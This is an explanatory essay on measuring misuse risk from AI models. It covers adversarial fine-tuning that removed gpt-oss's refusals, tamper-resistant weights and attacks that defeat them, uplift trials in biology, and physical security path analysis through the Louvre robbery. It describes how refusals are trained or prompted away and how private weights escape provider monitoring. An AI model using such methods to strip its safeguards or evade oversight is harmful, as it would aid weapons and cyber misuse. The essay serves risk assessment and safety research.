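Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected tasks. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests, but anyone who has the parameters can use it to teach the model to comply. Yet developers had usually estimated the harm from an open-weight release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version. "Uncensored" copies of many open models were already available to download, so an attacker might not need to do the training. Classifiers don't solve the problem, because whoever runs the model can choose not to run them.

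On a set of long written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After the retraining, it scored above the level of human experts, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 percent. Testing the released model only with prompts would have been misleading, because it would have shown that the model refused but not what it knew.

### An expert with a seven-figure budget

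Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong machine-learning skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. They also assumed the adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Expertise is probably the tighter of the two limits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

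The researchers used the same reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, and behaviour that earns a reward is strengthened. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on a general science test held up. They then trained one version in biology and another in cybersecurity.

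The adversary in this scenario needs more skill than the people OpenAI's risk threshold covers. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but no novice could carry out this training. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The scenario makes sense if a skilled group retrains the model and publishes it for others to use, much as one expert might publish a universal jailbreak.

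### What the biology training added

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions from public and internal collections. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find the errors.

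OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. That version was meant to represent the most an adversary could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting up a harmful project, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had done.

| Biology test | Expert level used for comparison | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
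|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The one-point lead could be due to chance, and the model card, which reports on the final release version, shows o3 ahead on that test too. SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the retrained model did, on average, about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a web browser.

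These comparisons are less reassuring than they sound, because o3 was itself close to the "High" threshold. METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, all except the one on errors in published procedures. The case that o3 and gpt-oss were below the threshold therefore depended heavily on whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work.

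Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with far less money and skill than OpenAI assumed could probably have achieved much of it.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model knew by filtering hazardous material out of its original training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both had received the training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut seems to have given little protection. Wallace and colleagues find this slightly reassuring, because an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back.

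### A hacker that gave up too soon

For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They gave the model a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, and blocked sites that contained the solutions. They then gave it professional-level challenges it had not seen, and five simulated networks in which it had to carry out an attack from start to finish.

The training had very little effect, and scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Neither the original model, the retrained model nor o3 completed any of the five networks without hints. OpenAI calls the cybersecurity results "comparable" to o3's, while Wallace and colleagues report that every version of gpt-oss scored lower.

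Removing refusals could not help, because the original model never refused these tasks. The browser did not help either. The retrained model did not try to use it in 74 percent of its attempts and found something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

The researchers also estimated how much repeated attempts would help. They started from the usual formula for the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so the researchers replaced the exponent *k* with *k*^α. If α were one half, for example, a hundred attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. After fitting this formula to the results, they estimated that the model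 would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts in private when searching published code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay hidden on a victim's network.

### The decision to release

OpenAI asked whether an adversary could raise gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

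Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for rating a model's capability "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can check how the researchers trained the model, but without the thresholds they cannot tell how close its scores came to a level OpenAI would have considered too dangerous.

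METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its review before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, but METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days.

### Is this the worst anyone could do?

OpenAI's researchers were probably better at malicious fine-tuning than most people who would try it, and they made worst-case assumptions about the attacker's skill, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. But a skilled team's failure to make a model dangerous in a limited time doesn't prove that nobody can. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their own attempt may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and left out some important skills, including finding previously unknown flaws in real software. Their model also worked with basic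 tools, although other studies had found that software that tracks progress and divides up the work improves results.

Attackers also have more time than OpenAI did. OpenAI had to decide before August 2025 whether to release gpt-oss, but people who downloaded the model can use it with any tool that appears later. For example, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b supervise instances of GPT-5.2, and it solved hacking exercises that it could not solve alone. Most of the skill came from GPT-5.2, which did not exist when OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

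The study also left out adversaries with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the weights for others to develop further. OpenAI considered this outside its threat model, but it is a plausible way for a more dangerous model to reach novices, since the start-up would have the money, the data and a legitimate reason to do the work.

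Using o3 as a benchmark also leaves out the attacker's risk of being detected. Someone using a jailbroken o3 sends every request to OpenAI, which may notice and close the account. A retrained gpt-oss avoids that risk, so it can be the better choice for an attacker even if it scores somewhat lower.

### A baseline that moves

Comparing a new open model with existing ones is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available to everyone. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases can add up to a dangerous level of capability. For example, if the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous capability, a score of 80 would be alarming, and each new release adds five points, then the sixth release reaches 80 even though none advances the frontier by much. Wallace and colleagues warn of this, and say that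 developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds.

The baseline moved even during OpenAI's own assessment. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Then two more Chinese open-weight models came out, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss on biology tests. The same model would have looked like more of an advance if OpenAI had finished its assessment before they appeared. (OpenAI had not retrained any of these rivals or given the two newer ones a browser, so it probably underestimated them.)

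Only the absolute threshold can stop this kind of creep, which makes METR's complaint about unpublished thresholds more serious. An unpublished threshold could also change without outsiders noticing.

### Open models in late 2026

The cyber capability of open-weight models has since risen substantially. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In one of ten runs it completed the whole attack, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and wasn't one of those OpenAI used, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a year earlier gpt-oss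 had failed on all five of OpenAI's networks, even though four were rated easy.

The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the institutes had switched off their safeguards. An ordinary attacker would first have to get past those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The models may therefore differ less in the help an attacker can get from them than in their ability.

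Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones mostly fall between three and seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first public closed model to match an open model's score on a general index. By this measure, the leading open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag in hacking appears to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for the newer GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

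An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) published results with its open-weight model Ergo in which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on one programming test but lost by 35.7 to 61.2 on a test of scientific computing. Someone planning a particular attack would care about the tasks it requires, and no published index measures those.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated that a long attempt on the same 32-step network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro was a weaker attacker, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus.

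The released versions of these models don't refuse much in any case. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September test in which the data company Scale AI gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44 percent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16 percent, and the best two on less than 1 percent.

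This large difference supports the argument that refusals by closed models will drive some attackers to open ones. But each prompt was a single message to the model as released. The closed models' developers can lower their models' rates further and ban people who keep trying, whereas the open model's 44 percent is closer to a minimum, because anyone with the weights can train away the remaining refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

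Few developers appear to have repeated OpenAI's experiment on today's much stronger models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came before anyone outside Moonshot could download the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, recommends treating worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". Governments still don't require such tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not yet cover open ones.

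Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly doing this. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening and monitoring and try to reverse the training. The delay may have been more useful than these safeguards, since it gave defenders time to fix their software.

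### Weights that resist tampering

A developer could release weights more safely if retraining them for harm were slow or damaged the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences meant to achieve this, and often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters slightly. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a review which found that the best of these defences withstand only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. An adversary with the budget OpenAI assumed could pay for far more steps than that.

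*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found the same pattern in 2018 among defences against adversarial examples. *TamperBench* tries to make the testing more consistent by running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with these defences and some without.

The defences may also guard against the wrong attack. Most assume that an adversary must teach the model something harmful, but a model trained on much of the internet already contains a great deal of knowledge. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates against the protected models rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. They propose a sturdier training method, which other teams will need to attack before anyone can rely on it.

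For now, a developer who releases a model's weights should assume that a determined user can remove its refusals. The model's knowledge and skill would remain, so OpenAI was right to measure those instead.

### Who has done this?

There is very little public evidence of criminals or states using altered open-weight language models. Wallace and colleagues cite four works for their claim that determined attackers may retrain open models for harm. Three are research papers about methods, and the fourth, from 2023, discusses FraudGPT and WormGPT, chatbots marketed to criminals.

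Such marketing is poor evidence. Xanthorox's sellers also claimed to have a private model, but Google found that it relied on commercial products. Google has separately caught hackers installing open-weight models on cloud networks they had broken into, but that doesn't show they altered the models. GTG-17002 had a self-hosted model, but Anthropic doesn't say what it was or whether anyone had changed it.

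The lack of cases in the companies' misuse reports is weak evidence that attackers rarely use altered open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google see the requests that reach their own services, and an altered model on a private computer sends them none. Anthropic learned of GTG-17002's model only because the researcher also used Claude. The better an open model works for an attacker, the less reason they have to use a service that might report them.

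Malicious fine-tuning might be rare, at least for hacking. The operators in Google's and Anthropic's reports got help from stronger models by telling them simple lies or dividing the work. Attackers who prefer an open model may not need to alter it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again. OpenAI's costly cybersecurity training added almost nothing to gpt-oss's hacking ability, so a criminal with a million dollars would probably gain more by spending it on something else.

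In biology, removing refusals made far more difference, and one person can do it for everyone by uploading the result. Anyone who downloads that copy needs only the hardware to run it, which for gpt-oss-120b is a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Download counts don't show why people want the model, and many have innocent reasons, such as research or privacy. Better evidence would have to come from computers that police seize or from investigations inside victims' networks, where Google found its examples.

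## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An adversary may not need an AI model, because search engines, textbooks, colleagues and existing skills are often enough for a hard project. Jailbreak tests don't account for these alternatives, so researchers also measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with AI than they would without it. Because a person's first attempt at a task affects their second, researchers usually give AI to one group, withhold it from a similar group, and compare the results.

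Suppose 100 people attempt a dangerous project with a model that answers every forbidden question, and eight succeed. Another 100 people have only the internet and a library, and seven succeed. The model would get the worst possible score on a jailbreak test, but its uplift is one percentage point, and flawless refusals would prevent only one success per hundred attempts. Now suppose a second model refuses 95 percent of forbidden questions, but one of its remaining answers explains the step where most people get stuck, and 30 people out of 100 succeed. This model does far better on the jailbreak test and has 23 times the uplift. (These numbers are invented.)

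### Two trials from the GPT-4 era

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial at RAND in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams used only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored the written plans from 1 to 9, and no plan was good enough to carry out. Plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, but a gap at least this large would appear about 64 percent of the time even if AI made no difference.

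RAND also ran three extra teams with different backgrounds. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and got the highest score, 5.24. But its chat logs and interviews indicated that jailbreaking had not helped. The team did well on the biology mainly because it read the academic literature carefully.

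That score may be too high, because the team's plan did not go through a formal review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the score below another team's 5.11. Still, the team's members knew how to get past refusals and got more out of published papers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI also noticed from the search histories that participants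 found step-by-step procedures online more easily than it had expected, even for quite dangerous agents.

The experts' larger gain is hard to interpret because OpenAI had given them a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. They may have gained more because of their expertise or because the model answered more of their questions. Refusals also complicate RAND's result, since one of its two models declined many detailed questions and its users went back to Google. Whether refusals are switched on determines whether a trial estimates the danger from the product as sold or the danger if its safeguards fail.

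Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither trial was conclusive and suggested using them to design better ones. RAND's comparison included only four teams without AI, whose scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work that they could not do without it.

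Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory but did not teach the techniques or say which materials to use. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so they could not have held the AI group back.

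Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without AI. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier.

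Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone learning to keep cells free of contamination may learn more from watching a person do it than from reading instructions. The models also often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and a novice is unlikely to notice such errors. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

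Neither group could ask another person for help. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. This kept human advice from affecting the comparison, but a real adversary could ask a colleague or hire a technician. If human advice can replace some of what a model provides, the trial may overstate how much AI adds for someone who can get that advice.

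Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller, with ten participants or fewer by Hong and colleagues' count. One was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which used employees who had never worked in a laboratory. The paper sets a stricter standard for "real uplift", requiring that AI make an untrained person competent at the work, so a group can do better with AI without showing real uplift.

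### Larger gains at a desk

Computer-based trials have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. The models dated from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, and the researchers estimated a 4.16-fold improvement (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). However, they did not assign everyone at random, and ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

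The models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. Refusals were not much of an obstacle, since nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

A fourfold gain on a desk-based task is compatible with a much smaller gain in a laboratory. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study only had to give a correct answer, while those in Hong and colleagues' study had to carry out the procedure. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends that future trials separately measure how AI affects finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure.

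*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, from Amazon. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some worked with an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

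Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count uplift as material if, on at least one measure, the model improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant margin of at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this test.

The experts also judged the model's instruction to be as good as a specialist's for 69 percent of the chemical plans and 68 percent of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A judge in a jailbreak test who saw only the model's answers could have rated the two areas about equally dangerous.

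Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated its content filter. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that safeguards can reduce uplift for people like the participants, but weaker evidence about actual attacks, because nobody carried out the plans and the grades are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

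### What a null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues' main result leaves open whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. They planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of people without AI and 40.4 percent of people with it to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did, which left very little data for a comparison. Given the low completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The main result alone cannot rule out that AI cut the completion rate by three quarters or raised it 2.6-fold.

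Developers sometimes add safeguards before a risk is proven. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's decision was based partly on notable uplift in its own trials. Two months later, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice such help.

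Opus 4 was also one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, which did not show a significant benefit. That result does not contradict Anthropic's assessment, because Anthropic was asking whether it could rule out a dangerous amount of help, and the trial was too small to do that.

These results also go out of date quickly. The models RAND tested were about half a year old when it published, and the laboratory trial ended before any of the Fable models came out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves. A lack of skill at asking questions partly held back participants in the 2025 trials, and a novice who hands over a whole design task needs less of that skill. People are also getting more practice with AI, so even a repeat with the same models might give a different result.

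The choice of comparison group can hide uplift too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a trial in which 20 participants used either Beam, the company's new open-weight model, or another open model. The median score was zero in both groups. Because nobody worked without AI, the trial could show only what Beam adds beyond the other model, not any uplift the two have in common. OpenAI's comparisons of gpt-oss with rival open models have the same limitation.

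### Would an expert gain more?

Most of these trials recruit novices, who are also the focus of tests for universal jailbreaks. Skilled people may gain less in relative terms and still be more dangerous. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and an expert's from 20 to 26 percent. The novice's chance quadruples and the expert's grows by less than a third, but AI adds only three successes per 1,000 attempts by novices, compared with 60 per 1,000 by experts. AI would therefore add more successes among experts unless novices made at least 20 times as many attempts.

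*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly distinguishes between kinds of attacker. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still have to do the physical work. Groups can pool their skills and equipment, so they do more with the same information. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a modest gain may matter more when they have specialists and advanced laboratories.

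Experts can also recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. They gained more in OpenAI's 2024 trial, although the difference in refusals makes this weak evidence. Neither the 2025 laboratory trial nor the Los Alamos pilot tested experienced biologists, so this laboratory evidence doesn't cover people like the trained scientists whom Anthropic found using Claude for work on viruses and toxins.

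### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025, a US special forces soldier caused an explosion in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. Neither the police nor OpenAI described a jailbreak, so he apparently got the information by asking ordinary questions.

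In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to a federal complaint against a man accused of supplying him with materials, the bomber had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Officials did not name the program at the time, and the public account does not show whether the bomber had to get around a refusal.

Chat records can show that an attacker used AI, but not how much it helped. To estimate uplift, investigators would need to know what the soldier would have done without ChatGPT, using a search engine and his military training. If ChatGPT saved him only an hour of searching, a refusal would probably have delayed him by an hour. A refusal might still have mattered if it had discouraged him or led someone to report him.

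Biological attacks are much rarer. RAND's 2024 report cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. The median death toll in those 36 was zero. Information about dangerous organisms was available for much of that time, so a lack of interest, skill or materials must usually have stopped people. AI may help with only some of those obstacles.

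CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It describes propaganda and recruitment as likely to be among the most important uses. A trial that measures only whether people can make a weapon would miss those effects.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, considers how a major cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack, describes two hypothetical scenarios, and covers mistakes by developers, the companies that distribute models, and governments. A trial cannot take such a wide view, because its organisers choose the model and give participants access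 to it. An attacker has to find a model or decide to do without one, and investigators could compare that choice with the predictions.

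## The Louvre robbery and how to measure the easiest path

An attacker deciding between a chatbot, a search engine and an accomplice is comparing paths to a goal. Security engineers have compared intruders' paths through buildings since the 1970s and have a standard way to calculate which path is weakest. The October 2025 Louvre robbery is a useful case for this method because investigators timed the robbery closely and an audit had identified the thieves' path years earlier.

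### Ten minutes on a Sunday morning

On 19 October 2025, thieves disguised as workmen parked a truck with a furniture lift beside the Louvre, on the road along the Seine. They rode the lift to a balcony, cut through a glazed door with angle grinders, and entered the Apollon Gallery while visitors were inside. They cut into the display cases and took crown jewels worth an estimated €88 million. The robbery took about ten minutes, according to The Journal's *Louvre thieves escaped with just 30 seconds to spare*. Naharnet's *One year after Louvre heist, where are the missing jewels?* (2026) reports that a year later the four main suspects were in jail awaiting trial and the jewels were still missing.

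The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records what investigators appointed by France's culture ministry told a parliamentary commission under oath. The alarm on the balcony door went off within two seconds, at 9:34, and the alarms on the display cases went off instantly. At about 9:35:30, the control room called the local police station. Staff watching the gallery's camera could see two men with grinders but could not tell how they had got in, because a blind still covered the glazed door. The police assumed the thieves had used the main entrance under the glass pyramid and went there first. Private guards outside the museum waited more than two minutes to learn that the break-in was on the river side. The thieves escaped with about 30 seconds to spare.

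One of the two outdoor cameras near the balcony was working. Its picture was poor but clearly showed the thieves setting up the lift and climbing onto the balcony, although the museum's director had told senators that no camera captured the break-in. Nobody was watching, because the control room had too few screens for its cameras, and staff brought up the picture only at 9:38. Smithsonian magazine's *Louvre Robbers Escaped With Less Than a Minute to Spare* reports that staff took up to eight minutes to do so, which suggests that the thieves were in view for about four minutes before the first alarm. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026) reports that members of parliament who visited afterwards found a defective camera facing the road where the truck had parked. This was presumably the second outdoor camera.

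### The audit nobody passed on

The jewellery company Van Cleef & Arpels had audited the gallery's security as a form of sponsorship when the museum restored the gallery. Witnesses date the audit to 2018, but the parliamentary inquiry's report dates it to 2019. According to Security Management's *Investigators Find That Avoidable Security Failures Enabled Louvre Heist*, the auditors identified the riverside balcony as a weak point that an intruder could reach with an extendable ladder. Portier and Corbière (2026) write in the inquiry's report, *Rapport sur la protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées*, that the audit described the method the thieves later used.

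The auditors recommended outdoor cameras, infrared beams along the balcony, a grille, and window glass as strong as that of the display cases. The museum replaced the cases but did not follow most of the other advice. One department managed the gallery's renovation and bought the cases, while another was responsible for the windows. The museum had removed the grille from the balcony door in 2003 and later decided against putting one back because managers believed firefighters needed access. Nobody had asked the firefighters, who told investigators that a grille with an automatic release would have been acceptable.

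The director who took over in 2021 had not seen the audit. One copy was in the museum's archives and another in the department that looks after the gallery. The auditors had marked the risk of intrusion dark red, but the museum's risk register scored it 8 out of 64, in the green band. Managers had lowered that score from 12 between 2022 and 2023.

Glass of the recommended standard would probably have delayed the thieves by at least the 30 seconds by which they escaped. Using the same tools, they took about three seconds to get through the window glass and more than 30 seconds to cut a hole in a display case that they could barely force their arms through. A hole large enough for a person would have taken longer. These times are evidence against the argument, made by some of the museum's defenders, that the audit was out of date because thieves did not have powerful battery-driven grinders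 when the auditors wrote it.

Noël Corbin, who led the ministry's investigation, said that the audit's recommendations "would have enabled us to avoid this robbery". He is probably right if the thieves would have kept to the same plan. But thieves who saw a grille and thicker glass might have brought heavier tools or looked for another window, and we can't infer from the timings on 19 October how they would have fared.

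An earlier audit, from 2017, marked every item red, its highest priority, according to the chairman of the parliamentary inquiry. A list like that does little to help a museum decide what to fix first.

### When an alarm comes too late

*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced a method for making such decisions, simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett worked at Sandia, a US government laboratory that has taught versions of the method ever since. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, where interruption means that guards reach the intruder before the intruder finishes. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, defines the probability of interruption as the chance that the guards get an alarm while they still have enough time to respond.

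A sensor therefore counts only if the remaining barriers will delay the intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive. Sandia calls the last place where this is true the critical detection point. Even a sensor that works perfectly beyond that point will alert the guards too late to stop the intruder.

Snell (2014) works through an invented case in which an intruder wants to sabotage a pump and the guards need 120 seconds to arrive. The intruder climbs a fence (0.1 chance of detection), crosses a yard (0.1), breaks through a door (0.6), crosses the inside of a building (0.1), cuts through a wall (0.7), and reaches the pump, where detection is certain. The intruder needs only 105 more seconds after the wall sensor would detect them, so detection at the wall or the pump comes too late to count.

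To find the chance of interruption, multiply the chances that each timely sensor misses the intruder, and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.71

The site detects every intruder, but in 29 percent of cases it does so too late. Someone who only listed the sensors would miss this.

Both alarms at the Louvre worked almost instantly, but by then it was too late to interrupt the thieves. The critical detection point was outside the building, somewhere between the parked truck and the balcony door. The outdoor camera was the only working device that covered this stretch, so the chance of interrupting the thieves was roughly the chance that someone was watching its feed.

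The investigators' three ways of gaining 30 seconds fit the method well. Stronger glass would have added delay after the alarm, watching the camera would have moved detection earlier, and telling the police which side of the building to go to would have shortened the response. EASI also includes the chance that an alarm reaches the guards, but the message at the Louvre did reach them and didn't say which side to go to.

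The full method treats all these times as uncertain, which can considerably change the estimated chance of interruption. In an exercise from Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), the guards take 146 seconds on average, and the intruder has 164 seconds of work left after the last timely sensor. The simple formula would give about 0.8, but the full calculation gives 0.54, because guards with an average of 18 seconds to spare will often be late.

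Students then improve the site one step at a time. Cutting the guards' response time to 90 seconds raises the chance from 0.54 to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay around the target raises it to 0.99. Finally, they add a vibration sensor to the inner fence, and the chance stays at 0.99. The sensor would have helped the original site, but by this stage the chance is already too high for it to add much.

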